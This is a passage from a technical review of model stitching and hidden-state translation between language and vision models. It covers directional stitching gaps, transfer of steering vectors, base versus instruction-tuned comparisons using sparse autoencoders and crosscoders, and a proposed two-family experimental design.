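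### Why a close vector can be useless

A model's later layers use some directions of a hidden state much more than others. Suppose a state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. A translator that gets the first coordinate exactly right and always returns the average for the second has an explained variance of 0.99, but its output is useless to the target. If it instead gets the second exactly right and returns the average for the first, its explained variance is only 0.01, but the later layers behave just as they would with the true state.

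Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, measured this effect in large vision models. They joined the early layers of SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, to the later layers of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. When they trained the connecting layer to match DINOv2's vectors at the join, the remaining distance there was only about 0.001, but it was much larger by the final layer, especially if the join was early. The researchers suggest that small errors build up as they pass through the target's layers.

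Stitching can also succeed when the translated vectors don't match the target's own. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed late layers of small image networks into much earlier layers of other networks, and some of the combined networks were still highly accurate. They suspect that the connecting layer doesn't reproduce the target's usual vectors, but finds different ones that lead to similar answers. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training the connecting layer on the final output can make the test too lenient, because the layer can exploit quirks in how the models make decisions, but training it to match vectors at the join can make the test too strict, because it also penalises errors that would have no effect on the later layers.

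### How stitching gives a direction

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made the point that stitching is directional while CKA is not. They calculate

stitching penalty = loss of the combined model − loss of the target model on its own.

A penalty of zero means the source's early layers work as well in the target as the target's own, and a negative penalty means they work better. In the image classifiers tested, early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the other way round. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images also improved a network trained on 10,000.

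Stitching also avoids a problem with explained variance. In an earlier example, adding a coordinate of pure noise to one model halved the score for translating into it. A target's later layers would not use such a coordinate, so failing to predict it would not lower the stitched model's performance. Noise in the source is harmless too, because the connecting layer can discard it.

A stitching gap depends on how researchers train the connecting layer. Mai and colleagues compared training the layer on the task alone with a two-stage method that first trains it to reproduce the target model's final vectors. They measured accuracy on a set of satellite images.

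| Join at layer | Task only: DINOv2→SigLIP2 / SigLIP2→DINOv2 | Two stages: DINOv2→SigLIP2 / SigLIP2→DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1 / 38.7 | 51.7 / 53.8 |
| 6 | 39.4 / 50.7 | 59.8 / 53.8 |
| 22 | 68.6 / 70.1 | 71.8 / 72.2 |

Training the connecting layer better shrinks the gap at layer 2 from 14 points to 2. At layer 6, it reverses the gap, from 11 points in favour of SigLIP2 as the source to 6 points in favour of DINOv2. Because the two models themselves did not change, much of the original gap came from poor training of the connecting layer.

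### Models of different sizes in the same family

Chen and colleagues stitched together smaller and larger language models from the same family. They trained affine maps to match vectors at the join, then measured the combined model's loss on web text. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better. "Up" means from the smaller model into the larger one. They report each loss relative to the target's own loss. The last column compares it with the source's own loss instead.

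| Models (own losses) | Direction | Combined loss | Compared with target alone | Compared with source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (3.60) and Pythia-160M (3.14) | Up | 3.99 | +27% | +11% |
| | Down | 4.21 | +17% | +34% |
| GPT-2 small (3.07) and medium (2.77) | Up | 3.08 | +11% | +0.3% |
| | Down | 3.35 | +9% | +21% |
| Gemma-2 2B (2.52) and 9B (2.36) | Up | 3.28 | +39% | +30% |
| | Down | 2.73 | +8% | +16% |

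For Pythia and GPT-2, the better direction depends on the baseline. Stitching up gives the lower loss, but stitching down comes closer to the target model's performance on its own. For Gemma, stitching down is better by every measure.

Each baseline favours one direction of stitching, because the weaker model's loss is easier to approach. The target is the weaker model when stitching down, so comparing with the target favours that direction, while comparing with the source favours stitching up. For example, when GPT-2 small is stitched up to GPT-2 medium, the combined model is almost exactly as good as GPT-2 small alone, so the translation seems to have lost very little, yet the combined model is 11% worse than GPT-2 medium.

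All six combined models did worse than the smaller model on its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model, generally the smaller one, limits performance in both directions.

The position of the join may explain why the direction with the lower raw loss differs between pairs. In the Pythia pair, the join comes after 4 of the larger model's 12 layers, so stitching up uses that model's last 8 layers and stitching down uses its first 4. Stitching up uses 14 of the larger model's layers for GPT-2 and 9 for Gemma, while stitching down uses 10 and 33. In all three pairs, the direction that used more of the larger model's layers had the lower loss. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but moving the join within one pair would test this explanation.

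Chen and colleagues also translated states into the other model's space and back, then continued running the original model. This raised the loss by less than 1% when the original model was the smaller one, and by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma when it was the larger one. The round trip never runs any of the other model's layers, and the training rewarded the two maps for undoing each other. So although the larger models seem to hold everything in the smaller ones but not the reverse, the result could simply mean that a longer vector has room for a shorter one, while translating into a shorter vector has to discard some directions.

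### Reading one model's states through another's output head

In their multiple-choice test, Gorbett and Jana translated the source model's final state and used only the target's output head, which turns a final state into scores for the next token. The 100 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. Gorbett and Jana compared both directions for five pairs of models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B.

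| Source → target | Source alone | Combined | Share of source's score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3-8B | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| Llama3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 48 | 83% |
| Llama3-8B → Llama3.2-1B | 58 | 58 | 100% |
| Llama3.2-1B → Llama3-8B | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama3.2-1B | 70 | 69 | 99% |
| Llama3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| Llama3-8B → Gemma3-270M | 58 | 49 | 84% |
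| Gemma3-270M → Llama3-8B | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma3-270M | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| Gemma3-270M → Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 21 | 95% |

Most of the 20-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B comes from Qwen being better at the questions. Qwen loses 2 points in translation and Llama loses 10, a difference of 8 points. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Using the same questions throughout makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but the 8-point difference could still be chance. The drop from 42 to 28 in translation from Llama3.2-1B to Qwen is less likely to be chance.

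Gemma3-270M's score of 22 is no better than guessing, which would give about 25. The high shares of its score that it keeps as a source therefore don't show that translation preserves knowledge. When Gemma was the target, its output head turned Qwen's states into correct answers 68% of the time, although Gemma itself can't answer the questions. This test doesn't require knowledge in the target, because the source has already computed the answer and the target's head only has to produce the right letter.

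### How the layer changes the gap

Gorbett and Jana also repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B at several depths.

| Layer | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through | 0 | 0 |
| One block before the end | 67 | 0 |
| Final block | 70 | 58 |

At the final block, the score in each direction exactly matches the source model's own score. Translation therefore didn't lower the score in either direction in this run, and the whole 12-point gap came from the difference in ability between the two models. Gorbett and Jana don't explain why the same pair scored 68 and 48 in their main results.

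Moving the join back one block widens the gap between the two directions from 12 points to 67. Moving it back further removes the gap because both directions fail. They conclude that the models are compatible only in their last one or two layers. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, who got working models by joining Pythia and GPT-2 models in the middle, although each pair came from the same family.

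The difference may come from the test. As Gorbett and Jana describe it, the translated state goes straight to the target's output head, whatever layer it came from. If so, the test skips the target's remaining layers, and even the target's own middle-layer states might fail it. Gorbett and Jana don't report running the test on those states. Doing so would also help to explain the scores of 67 and 0. Perhaps Llama's output head can decode states from before its last block and Qwen's can't, in which case the gap comes from a difference between the target models rather than from the translation.

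Their explanation is that a map into a wider space tolerates more error. Qwen's vectors have 3,584 numbers and Llama's have 4,096. But a linear map from a narrower model can't reach every direction in a wider one, so if width matters at all, it should make Qwen the worse source.

They also write that the maps fit the training data to machine precision even at middle depths. The figure is probably the numerical error in solving the equations. It can't be the translation error, because each target coordinate had only about 4,000 adjustable weights to fit 1.55 million token pairs. A fit that close would require two separately trained models to be exact linear copies of each other. The middle-layer maps may therefore have been poor translations.

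### Tokenizer overlap and source capacity

In a harder test, the combined models wrote answers to 100 instructions, and two other language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. Pairs of models with more similar tokenizers tended to get higher grades. Gorbett and Jana measured how often two tokenizers produce the same token at the same position in a text, and how much of their vocabularies they share. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the first measure and 0.82 with the second.

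A plausible reason is that a final state mostly encodes a prediction of the source's own next token. If the source predicts "unhappi" and the target's vocabulary has only "un", the target's head has to produce a fragment that the source didn't predict. The source must then continue from text split in a way that was rare in its training data.

Tokenizer overlap can't explain a gap between directions, because both measures of it are the same whichever model comes first. Translation from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B, both instruction-tuned, earned a grade of 4.13, more than twice the 1.86 for translation in the other direction.

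Gorbett and Jana conclude that the source model's capacity is the limiting factor. The results for small models support this conclusion. Every source with fewer than 2 billion weights scored below 2, including Llama-3.2-1B when translated into Llama-3-8B, which has the same tokenizer. The small models' own weakness doesn't fully explain these scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.00 on its own but 1.18 through Llama-3-8B's head, whereas Qwen2.5-14B scored 6.65 on its own and 4.43 through the same head. But small models also have shorter vectors, so the low scores could come from the limit on what a narrow source can reach rather than from a lack of knowledge.

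The Mistral-Nemo pair is evidence against that conclusion. Qwen2.5-14B is the larger model and worked well as a source for Llama-3-8B, so it doesn't lack capacity. The tokenizers alone can't be the problem either, because Qwen2.5-7B translated into Apertus-8B scored 3.94 with the same tokenizer overlap. Something about Mistral-Nemo as a target seems to be responsible. Source capacity doesn't explain every gap, though it limits how many questions a combined model can answer, because the source does nearly all the processing in this design.

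### Steering vectors from other models

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more requests. Transferring one requires much less from the source model than stitching does, because the target keeps its own states and processing and the source supplies only a single direction.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested this with the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For seven of their eleven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, they ran each model on pairs of texts with opposite answers to the same question. The steering vector is the average difference between the two states. They fitted a linear map between models, translated the vector, and measured the probability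 that the steered model gave to the answer showing the concept. The averages over the seven concepts are:

| | Qwen2 → Llama-2 | Llama-2 → Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target without steering | 61% | 55% |
| Target's own vectors | 78% | 64% |
| Translated vectors, map fitted on the same concept | 78% | 64% |
| Translated vectors, map fitted on another concept | 77% | 62% |

With maps fitted on the same concept, the translated vectors raise the average by 17 points in Llama-2 and 8 points in Qwen2. The targets' own vectors raise it by the same amounts, so this two-to-one gap comes from Llama-2 being easier to steer, not from the translation.

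The close match with the targets' own vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues fitted each of these maps on the same texts that defined the steering vector. Each concept had at most about 2,000 texts, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in a source vector, so a linear map can generally reproduce all the target's training vectors exactly. Such a map must turn the source's average difference into the target's average difference, which is the target's own steering vector. A source with no understanding of the concept would also produce a close match, as long as it gave the texts sufficiently different vectors.

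The maps fitted on another concept are a fairer test. They achieve 92% of the gain from the target's own vectors when translating from Qwen2 to Llama-2, and 77% in the other direction. Qwen2 was also the better source when paired with Llama-3.1. The source does seem to matter here, although all seven concepts use the same two-answer format, which makes it easier for a map fitted on one concept to work on another.

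Huang and colleagues also report that steering vectors from a small model work in a larger one. A vector for harmfulness made at most 54% of Qwen2-0.5B's own answers harmful, but 86% of Qwen2-7B's answers after translation. This may not contradict the idea that source capacity is the limit, because they again fitted the map on the concept's own texts. There were about 256 texts at most, fewer than the 896 numbers in each Qwen2-0.5B vector, so the translated vector would be a weighted sum of differences between the larger model's own states, with the small model supplying only the weights. They also tuned the strength of this kind of vector by hand, and report no test from the larger model to the smaller one.

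Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their maps on general web text. They translated steering vectors for 20 languages between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, then counted how often the steered model answered English prompts in the intended language.

| Target | Its own vectors | Translated vectors | Translated as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 32% | 22% | 71% |

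These are averages over the 20 languages. The larger model is the better source by success rate, but the smaller one is better relative to the target's own vectors, so comparing with that baseline again reverses the result. Here, though, the baseline is doubtful. The 9B model's own vector for French worked only 9% of the time, while the one translated from the 2B model worked 69% of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. The 9B model can clearly be steered into these languages, so its own vectors must have been poor, and we can learn little about translation from the 71%.

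The small model's vectors worked well for German, Spanish and French but almost never for Estonian, Latvian or Bulgarian. The larger model's vectors showed a similar pattern, and Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. Results were weaker when they transferred vectors for following formatting instructions between the tuned versions of the two models, especially from small to large. They suspect the maps handled chat formatting badly because the maps' training data did not include it.

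### Passing whole states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M

Zhang and Xin's experiment is a more demanding test of a small source model. This is the experiment in which a 30% blend of translated states nearly halved accuracy. They gave both models 396 questions that require combining several facts. Their linear map explained 88% of the variance in the larger model's states, once each state was scaled to length 1. Besides blending, they tried replacing the larger model's states completely.

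| States in the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Translated | 0.3% |
| Translated and rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Random, with the normal length | 0% |

The unscaled vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the model's own states, so their failure is no surprise. But correcting the length barely helped. States from the right question also did no better than states from the wrong one, so the larger model couldn't use whatever the translated vectors contained about the question, despite the high explained variance.

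Zhang and Xin also tried adding the translated vector at a strength of 1% instead of replacing the state. Accuracy was 9.3%, close enough to 8.8% that chance could explain the difference. Without rescaling, the vector was about one eight-thousandth as long as the state it was added to, too small to help or harm.

It is also unclear whether the smaller model had any useful information to pass on. When it wrote notes in plain text and the larger model answered from those, accuracy was 8.3%. The lack of improvement may be due as much to the smaller model's limited knowledge of the answers as to bad translation. That doesn't explain why replacing the larger model's states was so harmful, since it answered 8.8% of the questions correctly with its own.

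The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' stitching of Pythia models. Their combined model could still predict text, but less well than Pythia-70M alone, and a model that weak would probably answer very few questions of this kind. Average loss on web text is a much easier test than accuracy on questions that need several steps.

Zhang and Xin tested only translation from the smaller model to the larger one, so their experiment can't show a directional gap. Repeating it from Pythia-410M to Pythia-160M would show whether the failure depends on the source being smaller. That test would need easier questions, because it is hard to measure a difference when the target answers fewer than one in ten correctly.

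## Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version

A base model and its instruction-tuned version share an architecture, size and pretraining, so a gap between the two directions of translation must come from the tuning or from how researchers measure it. Yang and Eshraghian attributed their two-to-one gap to the tuning. Researchers have studied many such pairs, but mostly with methods other than translation.

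### What each account of tuning predicts

If instruction tuning adds features, such as a direction for questions about the model itself, and keeps all the old ones, the tuned version contains the base version's features, and translation should work better from the tuned version to the base version. If tuning discards features or merges several into one, translation should work better from the base version to the tuned version. Yang and Eshraghian give this kind of explanation. If tuning only rotates features or changes their sizes, a suitable map can undo the change, so translation should work about equally well in both directions.

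The accounts also limit how large a gap can be. If tuning only adds features, an ideal translator from the tuned version to the base version has an explained variance of 1. A translator in the other direction can't predict the new features, so its score falls by their share of the tuned version's variance. A share of 5% gives scores of 1 and 0.95, while a two-to-one gap requires a share of 50%. If tuning only discards features, the same arithmetic applies with the directions reversed. Tuning may also do both, which lowers both scores and can leave no gap, so the scores themselves matter as well as the difference between them.

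Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders can also help distinguish between the accounts. A sparse autoencoder describes one model's hidden states as combinations of learned features, and a crosscoder does the same for two models at once.

| What tuning does | Better source | Autoencoders applied to the other version | Crosscoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds features | Tuned | Only the base version's autoencoder misses something | Many tuned-only, few base-only |
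| Discards or merges features | Base | Only the tuned version's autoencoder misses something | Many base-only, few tuned-only |
| Rotates features | Neither | Both fail | Shared, with different directions |
| Rescales features | Neither | Both mostly work | Shared, with different lengths |

### Autoencoders trained on one version and applied to the other

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the active features. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the base version and another on the tuned version of each of three models, using a middle layer and text from the Pile. They then applied each autoencoder to the other version of the same model. The last column below gives the rise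 in next-token loss when the rebuilt states replace the original ones.

| Hidden states from | Autoencoder from | Explained variance | Active features per token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | Base | 68% | 95 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Tuned | 53% | 72 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | Tuned | 69% | 101 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | Base | 61% | 126 | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, base | Base | 74% | 22 | 0.36 |
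| Qwen1.5-0.5B, base | Tuned | 70% | 44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, tuned | Tuned | 76% | 27 | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, tuned | Base | 59% | 18 | 0.24 |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the two versions' hidden states are very similar, which fits the small rises in loss. But exchanging their autoencoders lowers explained variance more in one direction than the other, and the worse direction differs between the two model families. In Mistral, explained variance falls by 15 points on base states and 8 on tuned states, as if tuning had removed features. In Qwen, it falls by 4 points on base states and 17 on tuned states, as if tuning had added them.

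Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the number of active features changes too. In both families, reconstruction quality drops less where the borrowed autoencoder activates more features than the native one, and drops more where it activates fewer. Autoencoders generally reconstruct states better with more active features. Holding that number constant would show whether any gap remains.

The base autoencoder rebuilds the tuned Qwen's states less accurately than the native autoencoder does, yet the loss column shows that it harms the model's predictions less. The tuned Qwen predicts Pile text worse than the base version does, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29. Rebuilding its states from base features may push it back towards the base version's behaviour, which would lower the loss without reproducing the tuned states faithfully.

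The table also leaves out states with unusually large values, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the base autoencoder's explained variance on tuned states fell to 32% for Mistral and below zero for Qwen. Brief further training on tuned states fixed this. For Mistral, training on 5 million tokens raised explained variance to 65%, compared with 69% for an autoencoder trained from scratch on 800 million.

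In the third model, Gemma 2B, the autoencoders failed in both directions. Its base and tuned versions have unusually different weights. An autoencoder has fixed feature directions and can't correct for a rotation, so the failure doesn't show that tuning destroyed or added information. A fitted map might still translate well both ways.

Later tests mostly support using autoencoders trained on a base model to describe its tuned version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) applied base autoencoders to the tuned Gemma 2 9B while it answered requests, and they raised its loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the tuned version did. The paper suggests that tuning re-weights old features and adds some new ones that matter less for next-token prediction. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base autoencoder raised the loss by 0.863 in the base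 Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 in the tuned version. By 2025, researchers were relying on such transfer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to study tuned versions. These results limit how much tuning can add but don't show what it discards, because a base autoencoder could describe the tuned states perfectly even if half of its features never became active.

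### Counting features that only one version has

A crosscoder reads both versions' hidden states for the same token and produces a single list of feature strengths. Each feature has two direction vectors, one for rebuilding each version's state:

base state ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ, tuned state ≈ Σ fⱼtⱼ,

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and bⱼ and tⱼ are its vectors in the base and tuned versions. (The full formula also adds a constant vector to each sum.) If bⱼ is close to zero, the feature is tuned-only. If tⱼ is, it is base-only.

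Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each version had between four and five thousand features not found in the other. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two versions, which is evidence against a large rotation between their representations. But for a few thousand shared features, the two directions had little or negative correlation, perhaps because tuning changed how the model uses those concepts.

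In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues repeatedly found equal numbers of features exclusive to the base and tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They doubt that tuning really adds about as much as it removes, as the equal counts suggest. Leaving chat transcripts out of the data did not change the result. The method doesn't always produce equal counts, since the crosscoder recovered the correct proportions from artificial data with known numbers of exclusive features. But it did produce equal counts when the researchers gave both artificial models the same features and activated them at different times. The real models may likewise have the same concepts and use them in different contexts.

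*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways that training a crosscoder can produce features that falsely appear exclusive to one version of a model. The usual training penalty is a feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors, one for each version. If a concept is weaker in the base version, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the concept's base vector to zero, even though the base states still contain the concept. Training can also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature without increasing the penalty. Such splits raise the counts of base-only and tuned-only features equally, so they could contribute to the symmetry in Claude.

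To find features wrongly classed as tuned-only, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly each one should be scaled to best explain the base states, then divided that by the equivalent figure for the tuned states. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the tuned version, and a ratio near 1 means that both versions have it equally. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 67% of the supposedly tuned-only features had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues then trained another crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations and doesn't penalise vector length. Only one of its 134 tuned-only features had a ratio above 0.6.

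| Crosscoder | All features | Base-only | Tuned-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, length penalty | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, length penalty | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 |
| Gemma 2 2B, strongest activations only | 73,728 | 5 | 134 |

The count in the last row is biased toward showing that tuning adds features and discards almost none, because the tuned version's states are longer, as Minder and colleagues also found. They call a feature tuned-only if its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its tuned vector, and base-only in the opposite case. Suppose tuning simply made every state 1.3 times as long. A feature with a true base-to-tuned ratio of 0.25 would then measure 0.19 and count as tuned-only, while a base-only feature with a true tuned-to-base ratio of 0.18 would measure 0.23 and no longer count as base-only. Scaling both versions' states to the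 same average length first would remove this bias.

The small number of exclusive features matters more than the ratio between the two versions' counts. With only 139 exclusive features, the last crosscoder rebuilt 88% of the base version's variance and 87% of the tuned version's. A two-to-one gap in explained variance would require 50% of the variance to be new or lost, which these results make unlikely, at least in the middle layer that Minder and colleagues studied. Over full responses, however, the crosscoder's errors contained at least as much information about how the versions behave differently as its features did.

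### Moving states and directions between versions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, copied hidden states from one version to the other without a translator. They gave one version a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded one of its hidden states. They then gave the other version a matching false statement about Seattle, replaced the corresponding state with the recorded one, and checked whether the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, base states almost always shifted the tuned version's answer this way, but tuned states often failed to shift the base version's. Du and colleagues show these results as heat maps and do not give an average gap between the two directions.

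They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. If so, the tuned version should be the better source for a translator, yet the base version was the better source here. Both can be true because copying involves no map. The tuned version's later layers can still use the old features, but the base version's later layers were not trained on the new ones. A translator could remove the new features before passing the state on. The same change in a model can therefore favour one direction in copying and the other in translation.

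Du and colleagues also looked for a truthfulness direction, the average difference between a model's states for true and false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base version's direction classified the tuned version's states with 93% accuracy, averaged over six sets of statements, the same as the tuned version's own direction. Adding the base direction to the tuned version's states also changed its answers about as much as adding its own direction did (0.78 against 0.76, on a scale where 1 is a complete change). They ran both tests only from base to tuned, so the results show that the truthfulness direction survives tuning, but not whether transfer works better one way than the other.

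The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, gave a different result. Du and colleagues added it to the models' states on 100 harmless requests. Llama's official tuned version refused every request when they added its own direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. They take this as a sign that tuning changes the direction. However, when they added the base model's direction to a version that another team had tuned from the same base model, it refused 85% of requests, more than the 59% that the base model itself refused. The result depends on how the model was tuned, so a single tuned version can't represent instruction tuning in general.

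Several studies from 2026 suggest that tuning often strengthens mechanisms the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies the heads that matter most when the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. The two versions share seven of their top ten early heads and nine of their top ten late heads. The tuned version's top ten early heads have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base version. Choosing the heads by their effect in the tuned version exaggerates this difference, but the effects still grow by about a third across all early heads.

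*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar change near the output. The directions that determine which tool a model calls align 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly with the corresponding output tokens in tuned versions as in base models. A linear map can undo changes in strength, so they don't necessarily create a gap in explained variance.

Instruction tuning can still make a large difference in functional tests. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) finds directions for rhetorical style in both base and tuned models, but adding them to the base versions of Gemma 2 had almost no useful effect. The tuned versions scored between 3.52 and 3.90 out of 5, more than two points higher. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which uses the harmonic mean of three measures. The base models scored only about 1.2 for following instructions, and a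 model with that score can't get above about 2.4 overall, even with perfect scores on the other two measures. In Qwen2.5, the base and tuned scores differed by less than 0.7. The paper attributes this smaller gap to instruction data in the base model's pretraining, so "base" doesn't mean the same thing in every model family.

### Which layers change, and how

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on more than 60 language tasks together, and a separate specialist copy on each task. They used CKA to compare the specialists with both the jointly tuned model and the base model. From layer 10 onwards, the jointly tuned model resembled the specialists much more than the base model did, with the main transition in layers 10 to 15. In layers 1 to 9, it often resembled them less than the base model did. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that its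 early layers had become more general, but low similarity to specialists doesn't by itself show generality.

They also counted how many directions account for 99% of each model's variance. The counts were similar in the early layers, but higher for the tuned model from the transition layers onwards. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, likewise found that supervised tuning and training on human preferences spread representations across more dimensions. Both results go against the idea that instruction tuning generally compresses representations. They could mean that tuning adds features, but the count would also rise if an existing feature grew from negligible to noticeable.

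The pattern may differ close to the output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models and separated the few directions most tied to the predicted token from the thousands of others. Tuning sharpened the structure within that small group but did not add dimensions to it. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested autoencoder transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked well in the tuned version at five depths from layer 1 to layer 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest tested. A translation experiment that uses only final-layer states could therefore find a much larger effect of tuning than one that uses middle layers.

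The strongest argument for rotation comes from weights. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, split each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, W = UΣVᵀ. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tuning multiplied nearly all the stretches by about the same factor and changed U and V by nearly the same rotation. They did not find this pattern between two base models with different pretraining data.

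The shared rotation of U and V doesn't show that the hidden states rotate. If two of a matrix's singular values are equal, you can rotate the matching columns of U and V together by any angle without changing the matrix. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate those columns by a large angle. The shared rotation may therefore partly reflect how little tuning changes the weights. The crosscoders give more direct evidence about hidden states, and most of their shared features have nearly the same direction in both models.

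### A design with two families

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted translators in both directions between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with enough repeated runs to measure the difference in how well the two directions work. Such a study still couldn't separate the effect of tuning the source model from the effect of tuning the target model.

Adding a second family solves this. The base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B give twelve ordered maps, four within families and eight between them. The maps between families cover every combination of source family, source tuning and target tuning. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

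| Source → target | Llama to Mistral | Mistral to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Base → base | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Base → tuned | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Tuned → base | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Tuned → tuned | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Each effect is a difference between two averages of four scores:

- Family: Llama to Mistral averages 0.63 and Mistral to Llama averages 0.53, a difference of 0.10.
- Tuning the source: maps from tuned models average 0.57 and maps from base models average 0.59, a difference of −0.02.
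- Tuning the target: maps into tuned models average 0.62 and maps into base models average 0.54, a difference of 0.08.

Yang and Eshraghian's pair corresponds to scores of 0.68 from the base Llama to the tuned Mistral and 0.48 in the other direction. Of the 0.20 gap, 0.10 comes from the difference in model family, 0.08 from the tuned model being an easier target, and only 0.02 from the tuned model being a poorer source, the part their explanation addresses. In real data, the effects might not simply add. If tuning the source lowered scores for Llama but raised them for Mistral, the average would hide the difference, so researchers should also report the effect separately for each family.

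The four maps within families provide a check on these effects. The target effect minus the source effect is 0.10, so translation from base to tuned should score 0.10 higher than the reverse. The two versions are so similar that both scores may be close to the maximum. A useful baseline is therefore the source's own state without translation, which should already do well within a family.

Researchers should run all four models on the same texts and train each map several times, using a new random split of the texts each time. They should also repeat the comparison with centred and whitened states, and test the translations by stitching.

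Researchers should run each comparison twice, once with plain text and once with chat formatting. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of tuned-only features in Gemma 2 2B are active mainly on the tokens that mark where a user's message or a model's reply begins and ends. They also ran the tuned version's later layers on the base version's states, substituting the tuned version's states only at those tokens. This brought the output at least as close to the tuned version's as adding the half of the candidate features most specific to tuning did. If the effect of tuning appears only with chat formatting, tuning has mainly changed how the model represents conversations, not text in general. Both versions should receive the same formatting, and the scores should cover only the tokens of the text itself.

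Five runs of each map in both formats would require training 120 small translators, a modest amount of computing. The main weakness is that the four models come from only two families, which gives only two examples of instruction tuning. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty about these models, but they don't add examples, and the refusal results show how much two tuned versions of one base model can differ. A claim about instruction tuning in general would need more families and several tuned versions of each base model.

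## Comparisons between brains and networks

The two-family design wouldn't show how large a gap to expect between two models that differ only because of randomness in training, or whether changing a suspected cause changes the gap. Neuroscientists have tried controls for both questions while comparing image-recognition networks with monkey brains.

### Predicting a network from neurons

To judge a network as a model of vision, neuroscientists usually show the same images to the network and an animal, then fit a linear map from the network's units (the individual numbers in one of its layers) to each recorded neuron. The network's forward predictivity is the share of variance in the neurons' responses that these maps explain. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also fits maps from the neurons to each unit, and calls the resulting score reverse predictivity. *Nature Machine Intelligence*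 published the study in March 2026.

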